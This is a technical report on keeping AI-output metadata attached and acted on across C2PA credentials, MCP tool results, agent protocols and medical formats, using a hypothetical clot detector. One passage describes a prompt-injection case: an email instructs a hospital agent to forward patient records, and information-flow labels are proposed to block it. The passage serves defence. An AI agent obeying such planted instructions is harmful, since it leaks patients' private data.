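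Both methods require the image generator to store a copy of the manifest in a searchable database before the flood picture goes online. For a watermark, the generator also has to alter the picture slightly. If a social media site later removes the manifest, a checking tool can read the watermark or calculate the fingerprint and use it to search the database for the copy.

In version 2.2, C2PA added a standard way for software to make this search. It also keeps a list of approved watermark and fingerprint methods. The search still fails if nobody stored the manifest or the database has closed.

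A recovered record is weaker evidence than an attached one. If the site compressed the picture, the file's hash won't match the hash in the manifest, so the recipient can't use the hash to rule out other changes. Someone could have added a person to the flooded street, and the watermark might still lead to the original record, which doesn't mention them. It's worth comparing the picture with the original, or with a thumbnail if the manifest includes one.

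Matches can also be wrong. C2PA acknowledges that fingerprints aren't statistically unique. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites research showing that attackers can craft content that matches another file's legitimate record.

### How far the standard covers text

Content Credentials began with media files but now cover much of what a language model might write. Version 1.4 of the specification added formats based on ZIP files, including Word documents and e-books. PDFs can also contain a manifest. The manifest can identify which parts of a document came from AI. One C2PA example marks paragraphs three to five of the first section as AI-generated.

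Signed provenance could help with the CT case if the hospital sent its report as a PDF. The manifest could identify the language model that wrote the summary and mark the summary's paragraphs, and the doctor's software could check that nobody had edited the report afterwards. The clot detector's 87% and tested age range would still need custom assertions.

Provenance is harder to attach to plain text because plain text has no separate place for metadata. Version 2.3 of the specification added a method that encodes the manifest in Unicode variation selectors, characters that are normally invisible. A chatbot's answer could therefore include a signed record that readers wouldn't notice.

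The method works better for complete text files than for quoted passages. If a journalist copies one sentence from a signed answer, the copy may not include the hidden characters. Even if it does, the hash won't match, because it covers the full answer. The manifest and its certificates could also take up far more space than a short answer, so a company might prefer to sign a whole conversation, or only text that people are likely to publish.

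## Carrying the fields between AI agents and tools

A language model's answer may go to another program. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool's author can put almost any data in an MCP result, including confidence, model identity and scope, but the protocol doesn't require any of them.

### How a tool call works

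In MCP, the *client* connects an application's model to outside tools, and the *server* is the program that offers those tools. Suppose that the hospital has an agent that prepares notes for the next shift, and that a server offers the clot detector as a tool. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call has four steps:

1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. The list gives each tool's name, description and input schema, which is a formal definition of the data the tool accepts.
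2. The agent's model chooses the detector, and the client sends the server the scan's identifier.
3. The server runs the detector and returns a result.
4. The client passes the result to the model.

The result might look like this, in simplified form:

```
resultType:           complete                  <- required
content:              "Embolism: yes"           <- text
structuredContent:    embolism: true            <- data for software
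_meta
  serverInfo:         "radiology-tools", 2.1    <- recommended
```

The result is valid even though it omits the detector's score, version and tested age range. MCP also has no equivalent of FHIR's AIAST label, so the result would have the same form whether the tool was a language model or a simple calculator.

### What the July 2026 revision requires

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made the `resultType` field compulsory. According to the protocol's *Overview* (2026), "complete" means that the result contains the final content, and "input_required" means that the server needs more information. Neither value indicates whether the answer is right, and the specification's example of a failed tool call has the type "complete".

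Extensions to the protocol can add new result types, and clients must treat any type they don't recognize as invalid. A group of hospitals could therefore define a result type for AI findings that nobody has reviewed, and a client that didn't support that type would have to reject the result.

Some results must also include a cache lifetime and a sharing scope. The lifetime is the number of milliseconds for which a client can treat its copy as fresh, and the sharing scope controls whether shared intermediaries may store the result. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, these rules apply to lists of tools and to stored documents but not to the results of tool calls, so the clot finding has no expiry time. It's safer to include the model version in each result than only in the tool's description, because a client that caches the description for five minutes could show version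 3.2 for up to five minutes after an upgrade to 3.3.

Servers SHOULD give their own name and version in every result. In the example, these identify the program that offers the detector, not the detector itself. The radiology server could switch to a new version of the detector without changing its own version number, 2.1. If it sent the scan to another company's hosted model, the client might never receive any indication that the other company was involved.

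MCP doesn't verify the server's name and version either. The specification says they are for display, logging and debugging, and advises clients not to base their behaviour on them. Hospital staff could search their logs for results from a faulty server, but under this advice the agent shouldn't use the name and version to refuse those results automatically.

Each item of content has an optional priority field, and the specification's example shows an image with a priority of 0.9. This number indicates importance, but a programmer looking for a confidence score could easily mistake it for one.

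A developer can add a confidence value to `_meta`, the part of a message for additional metadata, under a name such as `com.example/confidence`. Other companies' clients will probably ignore it, as with private extensions in FHIR.

### The reply that had to name its model

MCP does require a model's name in one kind of message, but the maintainers plan to remove it. The message is part of a feature called sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's model. For example, a server that retrieves old scan reports could have the hospital's model summarize them, so the server's operator wouldn't need an account with a model provider.

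Model Context Protocol's *Class CreateMessageResult*, in the documentation for the official C# SDK, requires the client's reply to include a `model` field and recommends a specific identifier, such as "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022".

The model name in the reply is useful to the server because the client chooses the model. Under Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the server can only suggest a model, so a client without access to Claude might use Gemini instead. But the name covers only part of model identity, because the client can change the system prompt or ignore the requested temperature (which controls randomness) without telling the server. The user can also edit the text before the client sends it, and the reply has no specific field to record this.

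The July revision deprecated sampling in favour of direct calls to model providers. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* gives these reasons:

- Few clients supported sampling, although it had been in the specification since November 2024.
- It was complex to build, since a client needed human approval, a way to choose models, security measures and support for repeated tool use.
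- Servers could call a provider directly and have full control over the model and its settings.
- Sampling gave attackers an opening to plant instructions or extract data.

The change also affects whether the client and server both have the model's name, though none of these reasons concerns that. With sampling, the client runs the model and includes its name in the reply, so both sides have it. When a server calls a provider directly, it has the name of the model it requested, but the client receives only the tool's result. That result doesn't identify the model unless the server's developer adds a field for it.

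Sampling will stay in the specification until at least late July 2027, and removing it will take a separate proposal (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But in the Python kit, the original sampling call already produces an error on connections that use the new revision, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for that kit. The server must now return an "input_required" result and wait for the client to retry with the generated text.

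### Agent cards and monitoring records

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets one agent hand a task to another. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, version, provider, skills, and the kinds of input and output it handles. Another agent can read the card before deciding whether to send a task.

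The standard card gives the agent's version but has no field for the model, so a company could replace the model without changing the card. The list of skills is the closest thing to scope, but it consists mostly of descriptions, tags and examples. A clot-detection agent could include "tested on adults" there, and another language model might interpret it correctly, but the sorting program couldn't check it reliably. An agent can also declare an extension that clients must support, which hospitals could use to define fields for confidence and scope. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has since added a similar feature, an extension for server cards.

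OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, identifies models more precisely. It has one attribute for the model a program requested (`gen_ai.request.model`) and another for the model that responded (`gen_ai.response.model`). This helps when a provider accepts a general name and then picks a dated version.

These attributes go into a trace, a record of the steps software took to handle a request. MCP reserves a key in `_meta` for the trace's identifier, so staff could start from a tool call and look up which model responded. This works well if the hospital runs both the client and the server. If another company runs the server, the hospital may not have access to that company's part of the trace, and the company may have deleted it by the time a maker withdraws a faulty version.

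| Field | What it identifies | Does it arrive with the output? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server information | The server program | Yes | Recommended |
| MCP sampling reply | The model | Yes, but only to the server that asked | Required, but deprecated |
| A2A agent card | The agent | No, the agent publishes it separately | Required |
| OpenTelemetry response model | The model | No, it goes to a monitoring system | Recommended |

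### The dispute over untrusted hints

Even if a server supplies a field, the client has to decide whether to believe it. MCP's developers have argued about this problem in connection with tool annotations, which they added in March 2025. Apart from a display title, the annotations are four optional true-or-false hints about what a tool does:

| Hint | What "true" means | Value if missing | What a client might do if it is true |
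|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation step |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True | Warn the user |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call is safe | False | Try again after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The clot detector would be read-only, and if it ran entirely within the hospital it would not be open-world. A much less accurate detector would have the same hints, because they describe what a tool does rather than how reliable its output is.

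MCP requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a hint it had no reason to trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The developers eventually called all the annotations hints and left each client to decide how much weight to give them.

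In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers accepted that a server can claim to be read-only and then delete files, and recommended sandboxing or network controls wherever a user needs a guarantee. But they argued that such hints are still useful in some cases. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably believe their hints, and software that enforces security rules can check a hint against other evidence. Most clients, however, trust any server the user has installed.

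Hosmer's position seems too strict because some claims are worth acting on even when they come from an untrusted server. If an unfamiliar detector's output includes a warning that its maker never tested it on children, asking a person to review a child's scan does little harm, even if the warning is false. Believing a claim that the tool works at every age could do much more harm. However, a client shouldn't discard a finding just because an untrusted server gave it low confidence, since a malicious server could assign low confidence to hide a clot.

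The maintainers also suggested five questions for judging proposed annotations. Here is how a confidence field for the clot detector might do:

| Maintainers' question | Answer for a confidence field |
|---|---|
| What client behaviour does it enable? | The client can send uncertain findings to a person |
| Does it need trust to be useful? | Yes, if high confidence lets the client skip a review |
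| Could `_meta` handle it instead? | Yes, if the hospital controls both client and server |
| Does it help reason about combinations of tools? | Yes, if each tool defines its confidence clearly |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint for ordering a worklist, but a contract if treatment depends on it |

On the third question, the maintainers advise developers to try a new field in `_meta` first and return with evidence of how it worked in real use. Hospitals could start this way with a confidence field, without waiting for a change to MCP. The last question is harder for safety-critical uses, because the maintainers want guarantees to come from access controls or the software that runs the tool, not from annotations.

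The maintainers described adoption mostly without figures. They reported that many servers had no annotations, but not how many. The most common use of annotations was to decide when to ask for confirmation. No MCP client showed the annotations when asking a user to approve a call, and none let users filter tools by annotation. The nearest equivalent to filtering they found was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had turned on.

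They attributed the uneven adoption partly to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmation requests a nuisance and rely on sandboxing instead, while large companies want more annotations than MCP offers. A hospital's needs would presumably be closer to those of the large companies.

### Labels that follow the data

The existing hints describe a tool before anyone calls it. SEP-1913, a proposal from Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels to the data a tool returns. Morrow's summary in *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) lists labels for sensitive data, private data, content from outside sources and signs of malicious activity, plus a field for attribution.

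The proposal addresses a form of data theft that can happen when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages to outsiders. For example, an attacker could send the hospital's agent an email telling it to forward patient records. Language models can't reliably distinguish such instructions from the user's own. If the client tracked the labels, it could detect that the agent had handled both private data and untrusted content, and block outgoing messages.

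This works only if the labels persist from one step to the next. Under the proposal, sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A true-or-false label would stay true once any result sets it to true, and the list of sources would keep growing.

That list of sources would be a form of provenance. The proposal's labels don't cover confidence, model identity or scope, but these could be carried forward in the same way. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent that writes a reply based on two emails. Alex and Priya may read one of the emails, and Alex and Marco may read the other, so only Alex may automatically receive the reply. Scope could follow the same rule. If one tool was tested on people aged 18 to 90 and another on people aged 40 to 80, the scope of an output based on both would be ages 40 to 80.

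Confidence needs a different rule because errors build up across steps, and carrying forward the lowest value would not account for that. If three steps are each 90% likely to be correct, the chance that all three are correct is 73% when their errors are independent, but only 70% when the errors never coincide. A cautious client could add up the chances of error at each step if the confidence values were calibrated.

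SEP-1913 has made little formal progress. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed it as a draft in April 2026, and in late November it was still not among the accepted or final proposals in the protocol's index. The group that discusses annotations can only make recommendations, and its charter still left open whether tool responses should have annotations at all.

Developers have begun experimenting anyway. The code kapil8811 proposed for the group's experimental repository, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, includes a sample clinic server with eight annotated tools. Microsoft and GitHub have gone further with a similar scheme that puts labels in `_meta`. GitHub's server adds the labels if the client requests them, and an experimental setting in the Copilot command-line tool carries them into later calls. Microsoft plans to work with MCP's developers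 on a standard.

The scheme labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. "Trusted" means outsiders couldn't have tampered with the data, not that the data is accurate. *Package ifc*, the documentation for GitHub's labels, treats files in a private repository as trusted because only collaborators can change them. By the same reasoning, a finding from the hospital's own detector would be "trusted" whether its score was 0.51 or 0.99.

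GitHub gives a list of search results a single label, so one private item makes the whole list private. This makes sense for secrecy, because an agent that has read the list could copy all the items. A single label wouldn't work for confidence, because a list of ten scan findings needs ten separate values.

These labels still depend on the server's honesty. The receiving organization could instead add its own labels through a gateway between the client and the server. Microsoft has released such a gateway, and *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes another, which enforces security policies using labels from a developer or administrator. This could work well for scope, because hospital staff could enter "tested on adults" once for each version of the detector. They couldn't enter confidence scores this way, because only the detector can supply its score for a particular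 scan.

### Making the fields compulsory for one tool

A tool's author can require all three facts today by writing an output schema, which defines the structured data that the tool returns. This schema would work for the clot detector:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "embolism":       { "type": "boolean" },
    "probability":    { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 },
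    "model_version":  { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 },
    "tested_age_min": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
    "tested_age_max": { "type": "integer", "maximum": 120 }
  },
  "required": ["embolism", "probability", "model_version",
               "tested_age_min", "tested_age_max"]
}
```

If a tool has an output schema, the server MUST return structured data that conforms to it. Clients only SHOULD check, so a client could accept an incomplete result without breaking the rules. If the client does check, it will catch some errors and miss others:

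| What the detector's result contains | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No model version | No | A required field is missing |
| A probability of 87 | No | The maximum is 1 |
| A model version of "not specified" | Yes | Any text is allowed |
| Version 3.3, although version 3.2 read the scan | Yes | The schema can't show which version ran |
| A probability of 0.87 that is really a raw score | Yes | Both are numbers between 0 and 1 |
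| A tested range of 0 to 90, although the maker tested only adults | Yes | Both ages are allowed |
| A tested range of 90 to 18 | Yes | The schema checks each age separately |
| Correct values for a 16-year-old's scan | Yes | The schema doesn't include the patient's age |

A stricter schema could catch a few more errors. A list of permitted versions would exclude "not specified", although it couldn't detect a result that falsely named another version on the list. The July revision also allows conditions in output schemas. If the result included the patient's age, the schema could require a warning field to be true for anyone under 18. The client would then reject a 16-year-old's result if the warning was missing, but it would still rely on the server to report the right age.

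Requiring a value can also lead to false ones. If a server has no record of which detector version it is using, it has to either return an error or fill the field with a made-up value. The author could avoid this by keeping the field compulsory but allowing `null` to mean "unknown". A client could then send those results to a person.

The server's author can remove a required field from the schema in a later version. A hospital that depends on the age range should therefore have its client compare the current schema with the one the hospital approved, and stop using the tool if they differ.

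A complete and accurate set of fields may still fail to reach the agent's model. An MCP result can contain the same answer as both structured data and text, but the output schema covers only the structured data. The specification recommends repeating the structured data in the text, but in one of its examples the text gives two users' names and email addresses and omits their identifiers, which are in the structured data. If the clot detector's text were just "Embolism: yes", a client that gave its model only the text would leave out the probability, the version and the age range, even though the result had passed every check.

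## Keeping the fields attached as outputs are copied and converted

An MCP client that passes only the text of a result to its model drops every other field in one step. Most outputs go through several steps, and any of them can drop the fields. If each of five steps keeps the fields 90% of the time and the losses are independent, about 59% of outputs (0.9⁵) still have their fields at the end. At 99% per step, about 95% do.

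Real losses usually aren't independent. A program that strips the record from one photo will generally strip it from the next, so a given transfer tends to keep nearly all records or almost none. Fixing a transfer that strips every record therefore helps more than improving one that already keeps most of them. If the other four transfers each keep 90%, bringing the fifth from zero to 90% raises the share of records that arrive from zero to 59%, while improving it from 90% to 99% raises that share only from 59% to 65%.

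Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, describe a North American newsroom where two systems stripped photos of their Content Credentials. According to one of the newsroom's engineers, the software that imported photos removed the credentials until the newsroom persuaded the vendor to fix it. Even after the fix, the photos reached readers without credentials because the content management system they went into next didn't support the standard.

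### How a transfer loses fields

When someone uploads the flood picture to a social media site, the site may re-encode it, which means decoding it and saving new, often smaller copies. Each copy contains only the metadata that the site's software writes to it. Even if the software copies the record, the new picture will not match the hash stored in the record.

A screenshot loses more, because it captures only what is on the screen. The new file has no link to the original, and any metadata it has describes the device that took the screenshot.

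Copying an output into free text can keep a value but lose its meaning. If the doctor in the CT case types "clot on scan, AI 87%" into a letter, the letter contains the number but not the code that identified it as the certainty of a finding. A program reading the letter would have to find the number in the sentence and guess what it referred to.

Keeping the fields attached is harder when another language model summarizes the output, because the summary is a new output that the old record doesn't fit. Unless the software running the model writes a new record, the reader has only the summary's text, and a model condensing ten findings into a paragraph could easily keep "clot" and drop "tested only on adults".

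### Converting between medical formats

Converting a file can lose information even when the conversion follows a published standard. Annotation and Image Markup (AIM) is a format for storing marks and measurements on medical images. DICOM (2024) gives field-by-field instructions for turning an AIM file into a structured report, and warns that any information not copied "will be lost". The conversion is meant to be reversible, but some files won't be exactly the same after they are converted to a report and back.

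Suppose that a hospital converts the clot detector's report to AIM for a research project and later converts it back. Going by DICOM's instructions, the report could change like this:

| Field | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | CT of the chest | Imaging procedure | AIM has no information about the procedure |
| Verification | Verified | Unverified | The conversion gives every report this value |
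| Software version | 3.2 | 3.2 or missing | The field is optional in both formats |
| Series identifier | The original number | Possibly a new number | The converter generates one if the AIM file has none |

An AIM file can also list several codes for a finding's type, but the conversion can copy only one of them to the report.

DICOM describes the omissions as harmless "from the perspective of the relevant use cases". That may be right for a researcher who wants to measure tumours, but it is wrong for the sorting program, which needs the scan type and body region to check whether a scan falls within the detector's scope. People who write converters can't foresee every later use, so it would help if converters at least listed the fields they drop.

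Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AI results lose fields between the image archive, the radiologist's report and the patient record, but there are many points where they could. In the HIMSS demonstration, for example, a router extracted notes from a structured report and sent them to the patient record in a separate message, so any field it didn't extract would have gone no further than the archive. A hospital could measure its own losses by sending a test result with every field filled in and comparing what arrives at each stage.

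### Accidents, privacy policies and deliberate removal

The newsroom lost its records by accident, but other organizations remove metadata as policy, often without AI in mind. According to an early edition of C2PA's implementation guidance, many publishers, including the *New York Times*, stripped metadata from images.

Privacy can be a good reason to remove a provenance record. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker uses editing software that supports Content Credentials because her distributors require it. The software asked for her name, email address and country at installation. She then films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to reporters anonymously. A record that nobody could remove might identify her. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that photographers sent to hostile places deliberately carry cameras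 that don't support the standard, because they fear someone could use the metadata to track them.

To protect privacy, a site could delete the photographer's name and location but keep the statement that AI made the picture. Hospitals have a similar choice when they remove patients' details from scans before sharing them. A tool that deleted every field it didn't recognize would protect the patient, but it would also delete the detector's confidence and the age range it was tested on, neither of which identifies anyone.

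People may also remove the record deliberately. Someone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photo has an obvious motive to do so, and C2PA states that its design does not protect against complete removal.

In all three cases the recipient gets a file without a record, but the remedies differ. Changing the settings can fix accidental removal, and a more selective rule can fix an overly broad privacy policy. Neither will stop a person who is determined to remove the record, so the recipient would have to recover it from somewhere else.

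### What the platform tests measured

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They confirmed that the file had a Content Credential naming OpenAI, then posted the video to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

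The test used only one clip per platform, so it can't show how often each platform loses records, and it didn't cover still images. But a loss on all eight platforms is hard to attribute to chance.

A larger test measured labels. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The journalist posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content:

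| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts (33%). Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits.

IPTC found that many of the missing labels in March came from mismatches between generators and platforms. Meta's generator put the AI code in ordinary IPTC photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in a Content Credential. LinkedIn recognized everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, apparently because it read only Content Credentials. Pinterest read both kinds of metadata but couldn't interpret Google's more complex credentials.

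If the three companies' tools supplied equal numbers of files, each of these platforms would have missed all of one company's files, which fits the 67% scores. The failures were therefore mostly predictable, and repeating an upload would not have helped. IPTC recommends that generators write the code in both places, which seems sensible because the platforms wouldn't have to change anything. It would also help with files from Meta's tool, which, according to Indicator, did not seem to have Content Credentials to begin with, so the platforms had none to strip.

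A platform can label an output without keeping its record. For example, a site can read the record on upload, show "AI-generated" beside the flood picture and give viewers a copy with no metadata. A newspaper that downloaded that copy would not know that AI made the picture. A site can also read the record and show no label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead work on the standard, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data only for internal purposes.

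Labels can also appear without any record. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, YouTube now adds these labels whether or not the creator discloses the use of AI. A future audit could therefore find many more labels even if no more records survived.

Only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically in a June 2026 test by AI Identifiers, cited in Rubinlake's technology review *Digital Provenance*. On the other six, the obstacles were file-transfer limits, moderation procedures or older content management systems that strip metadata.

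IPTC's Metawatch project looks for records in images that are already on websites. As of 1 July 2026, the date of the latest run listed in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, it had found records in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site, and without them the share is about 0.16%.

Of the 15 records, 13 were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing. IPTC says this typically happens when a content delivery network (a group of servers that supplies copies of a website's files) re-encodes the image.

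The share was only 0.09% in May, when Metawatch found four images with records. It's too early to call the increase a trend because, judging by the figures, the sample also grew by about half, and the added images may have come from different kinds of sites.

Metawatch shows how rarely a visitor to the sampled sites would come across a Content Credential, but not how many credentials the sites stripped, because nobody knows how many of the 6,845 images ever had one. Measuring stripping requires a test like the *Post*'s, in which the testers know what the file originally contained.

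### Keeping the record or finding it again

A publisher can do much to keep embedded records intact on its own systems. IPTC (2026) advises news organizations to set their content delivery networks to preserve metadata, which most networks can do. If a content management system makes several sizes of an image, the publisher needs to sign each one. But a publisher can't control what happens to a file after it leaves those systems, so IPTC also recommends watermarks or fingerprints that lead to a stored copy of the record.

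*Content Credentials*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes "Durable Content Credentials", which combine the embedded record with both of these methods. The combination could help a lot. If 59% of records arrive with their files and a lookup recovers 80% of the others (the 80% is an invented figure), the recipient has a record in 92% of cases.

Some watermarks identify only the company. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company was combining Content Credentials with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, and offering a public checking tool. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, OpenAI's reasoning is that a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot but metadata can hold more information. A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*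 shows the difference. If the Content Credential survives, the tool can return the issuer, the model and the time of generation. If only the watermark survives, the recipient may learn only that the picture came from OpenAI's tools.

The recipient also needs to know which tool to try. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those detectors. Someone with an unfamiliar picture might have to try six tools and would still have no way to check for output from the other seven companies. Microsoft's researchers concluded that no single method is reliable and that combinations also have limits, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

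Many medical results, such as "embolism: yes", are too short to hide a watermark in, unlike an image with millions of pixels. A registry would suit these results better. The detector's software would give each output a short identifier and store the full record under it. If the doctor copied "AI result 48213" into a letter, the identifier would survive printing and retyping, and another hospital could use it to look up the confidence, version and tested age range.

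Under C2PA's early guidance, software can similarly replace a media file's embedded record with the web address of a stored copy, which also makes the file smaller. But the address is itself metadata, so a site that strips metadata would remove it too.

A registry's owner can also update it later, for example when the maker withdraws version 3.2.

The drawbacks are that the registry has to keep running for as long as anyone might need the result, its operator can see who looks up what, and another hospital would need permission to use it. Conversions can also change identifiers. Under DICOM's AIM instructions, if a converter places copies of a report in several studies, each copy gets a new identifier. The lookup would fail unless the registry linked the new identifiers to the old one.

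| | Embedded record | Watermark plus lookup | Registry and identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to survive | The whole record | The hidden signal and a stored copy | The identifier and a stored copy |
| Can it survive a screenshot? | No | Often | Only if the identifier is visible |
| Does it work for a one-word finding? | Yes, in a format with fields for it | No | Yes |
| Does it work offline? | Mostly | No | No |
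| Can the owner correct it later? | No, not in copies already sent | Yes, in the stored copy | Yes |

An embedded record with an identifier is probably the best choice for the clot detector. The sorting program could then read the fields without waiting for a lookup, and staff could use the identifier to retrieve any fields that a conversion had removed.

### What a missing record means

Critics and supporters of Content Credentials agree that records go missing. According to Rubinlake, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the US research organization RAND, warns against overstating what these systems can do for security. IPTC, which supports the standard, describes the metadata as "removable by design". It argues that many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons, and that forcing them to keep it might harm compatibility and users' control over their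 files.

They may differ more on what a recipient should conclude from a missing record. IPTC hopes that a missing record will eventually be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. But someone who looks for AI labels could conclude the opposite, that a picture with no AI record is a real photo. Which conclusion is closer to the truth depends on how many AI tools and cameras attach records and how many records survive.

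Suppose that a site has 500 AI pictures and 500 photos, and that 60% of the AI pictures started with a record. The other figures in this table are invented too:

| Photos that started with a record | Records that survive | Pictures now without a record | Share of those made by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 930 | 47% |
| 10% | 95% | 668 | 32% |
| 95% | 95% | 264 | 82% |

In the top row, a missing record barely changes the chance that the picture is AI, which is 50% before the check and 47% after it. In the middle row, platforms have stopped stripping records but few cameras create them, so a picture with no record is more likely to be a photo. A missing record is a reason for suspicion only in the bottom row, where nearly all cameras sign their photos. The web is much closer to the top row, since only 0.22% of Metawatch's images carry a record.

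An honest sender may also have good reason to leave the record out. Schellmann and Kshirsagar point out that if photographers in dangerous places avoid the standard, the riskiest reporting will look the least verified. The World Privacy Forum notes that missing C2PA metadata can count against content when C2PA is used to judge trust.

A missing watermark does not prove that content is genuine. In July 2026, a fake photograph of US Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread online, and detection tools identified it by its invisible watermark. McConnell's office then released a real photograph. According to Schellmann and Kshirsagar, some tools found no sign of AI in it and others reported a low probability, but none could prove that it was genuine. OpenAI tells developers that a "not_detected" result means only that the check found no evidence, and does not prove that a person or another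 company's tools made the content.

A missing record is informative if the recipient has good reason to expect one. Katz (2026) makes this argument about court evidence in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*. Katz, who works for a company that sells provenance technology, accepts that a missing record "proves little by itself", because many cameras don't create one and platforms often strip them. But if the party presenting a picture could have signed it and didn't, a court might reasonably ask why. Katz expects such cases to become more common as new laws take effect, including a Californian law that will ban large platforms from stripping these records starting in January 2027.

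A hospital can create that expectation on its own systems by requiring in its contract that the clot detector send a version number with every result, and by confirming through tests that the archive and the patient record both keep the number. A result without one then points to a fault.

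## Making receiving software act on the fields

A field can be preserved through every copy and conversion and still have no effect, because the receiving software may be older than the field. A format's designers have to decide in advance what such software should do. They can let it ignore unfamiliar fields and use the rest of the data, or they can mark a field as *must-understand*, which requires software to reject the data if it can't interpret that field.

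### Ignore or reject

Security certificates, the files that let a browser check a website's identity, label each extension as critical or non-critical. Under RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates, software MUST reject a certificate with a critical extension it doesn't recognize, but MAY ignore an unfamiliar non-critical one. One critical extension limits an organization to issuing certificates for particular domains. Software that ignored it could accept a certificate the organization had no authority to issue.

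FHIR makes a similar distinction between two kinds of extension. Software should ignore ordinary extensions it doesn't recognize, but HL7's *Extensibility* requires senders to use a *modifier extension* for anything that is unsafe to ignore. One example is an "anti-prescription", a medication request with an extension that reverses its meaning. A program that ignored the extension would read an instruction to avoid a drug as an order for it.

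FHIR is more flexible than the certificate rule about what happens next. A program that finds an unfamiliar modifier on data it processes can do any of the following:

- reject the data
- show a person the resource's text summary and leave the coded data alone
- ask a person to check the modifier before it continues
- attach a warning to whatever it produces from the data

Systems that only move whole resources unchanged don't have to check for modifiers, so a router can forward a resource with modifiers it doesn't understand. A program can also ignore a modifier on an element it doesn't use. FHIR's developers discussed this exception in *Where are we on my isMod tracker* (Haas, McKenzie and Moehrke, 2018). Moehrke thought the term "mustUnderstand", from the older messaging format SOAP, was clearer than "modifier". McKenzie objected that it would wrongly imply that software can never ignore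 the element.

A FHIR profile that flags an element as "must support" has to explain whether software must store the element, display it or use it in decisions, because the flag itself doesn't define support, according to HL7. The flag is therefore not a must-understand rule, despite its name.

### Can software ignore the AIAST label?

Under base FHIR, receiving software that doesn't recognize the AIAST label may process a result as if it were unlabelled, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. AIAST is a security label, and HL7's *Security Labels* leaves the treatment of unrecognized labels to local agreements, without which labels "might not all be recognized and enforced". The draft of FHIR Release 6 keeps nearly the same wording. The marks on individual AI-written elements are ordinary extensions, so software may ignore those too.

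AIAST belongs to a category of security label that describes the integrity of data, and it contains no instruction for recipients to enforce. HL7's AI transparency guide doesn't add one. HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* stresses that recipients must enforce the "handling caveats" of security labels and carry the labels forward, but handling caveats are a separate category, made up of instructions such as a ban on disclosure.

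HL7 could mark AI involvement with a modifier extension, which receiving software must understand before it processes the content. It could also use `implicitRules`, an element that points to rules the software must understand when processing the content. But HL7 defines AI so broadly that older systems might then refuse a letter because software had summarized one paragraph. A must-understand field seems better suited to a narrower fact, such as a patient's age being outside the tested range.

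### The chest CT case under both rules

Suppose the clot detector's maker adds "tested on adults" to the 16-year-old's result. The table shows what the sorting program would do.

| Encoding | Program that knows the field | Program that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extension | Compares the range with the patient's age and asks for human review | Moves the patient up the list |
| Modifier extension | The same | Rejects the result, or involves a person in one of the ways listed above |

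Rejection isn't always safer. If the patient really has a clot and the program sends its error message to a log that nobody reads, rejection could delay treatment. The hospital should therefore specify that its software prompts a person to check, since HL7 also permits silent rejection.

An ordinary extension can also be lost when software edits the element containing it. HL7 advises a system that edits an element to remove any extensions it doesn't understand, because the edit may have made them wrong. A small correction to the finding could therefore delete the age range. By contrast, software isn't allowed to edit an element that has a modifier extension it doesn't understand.

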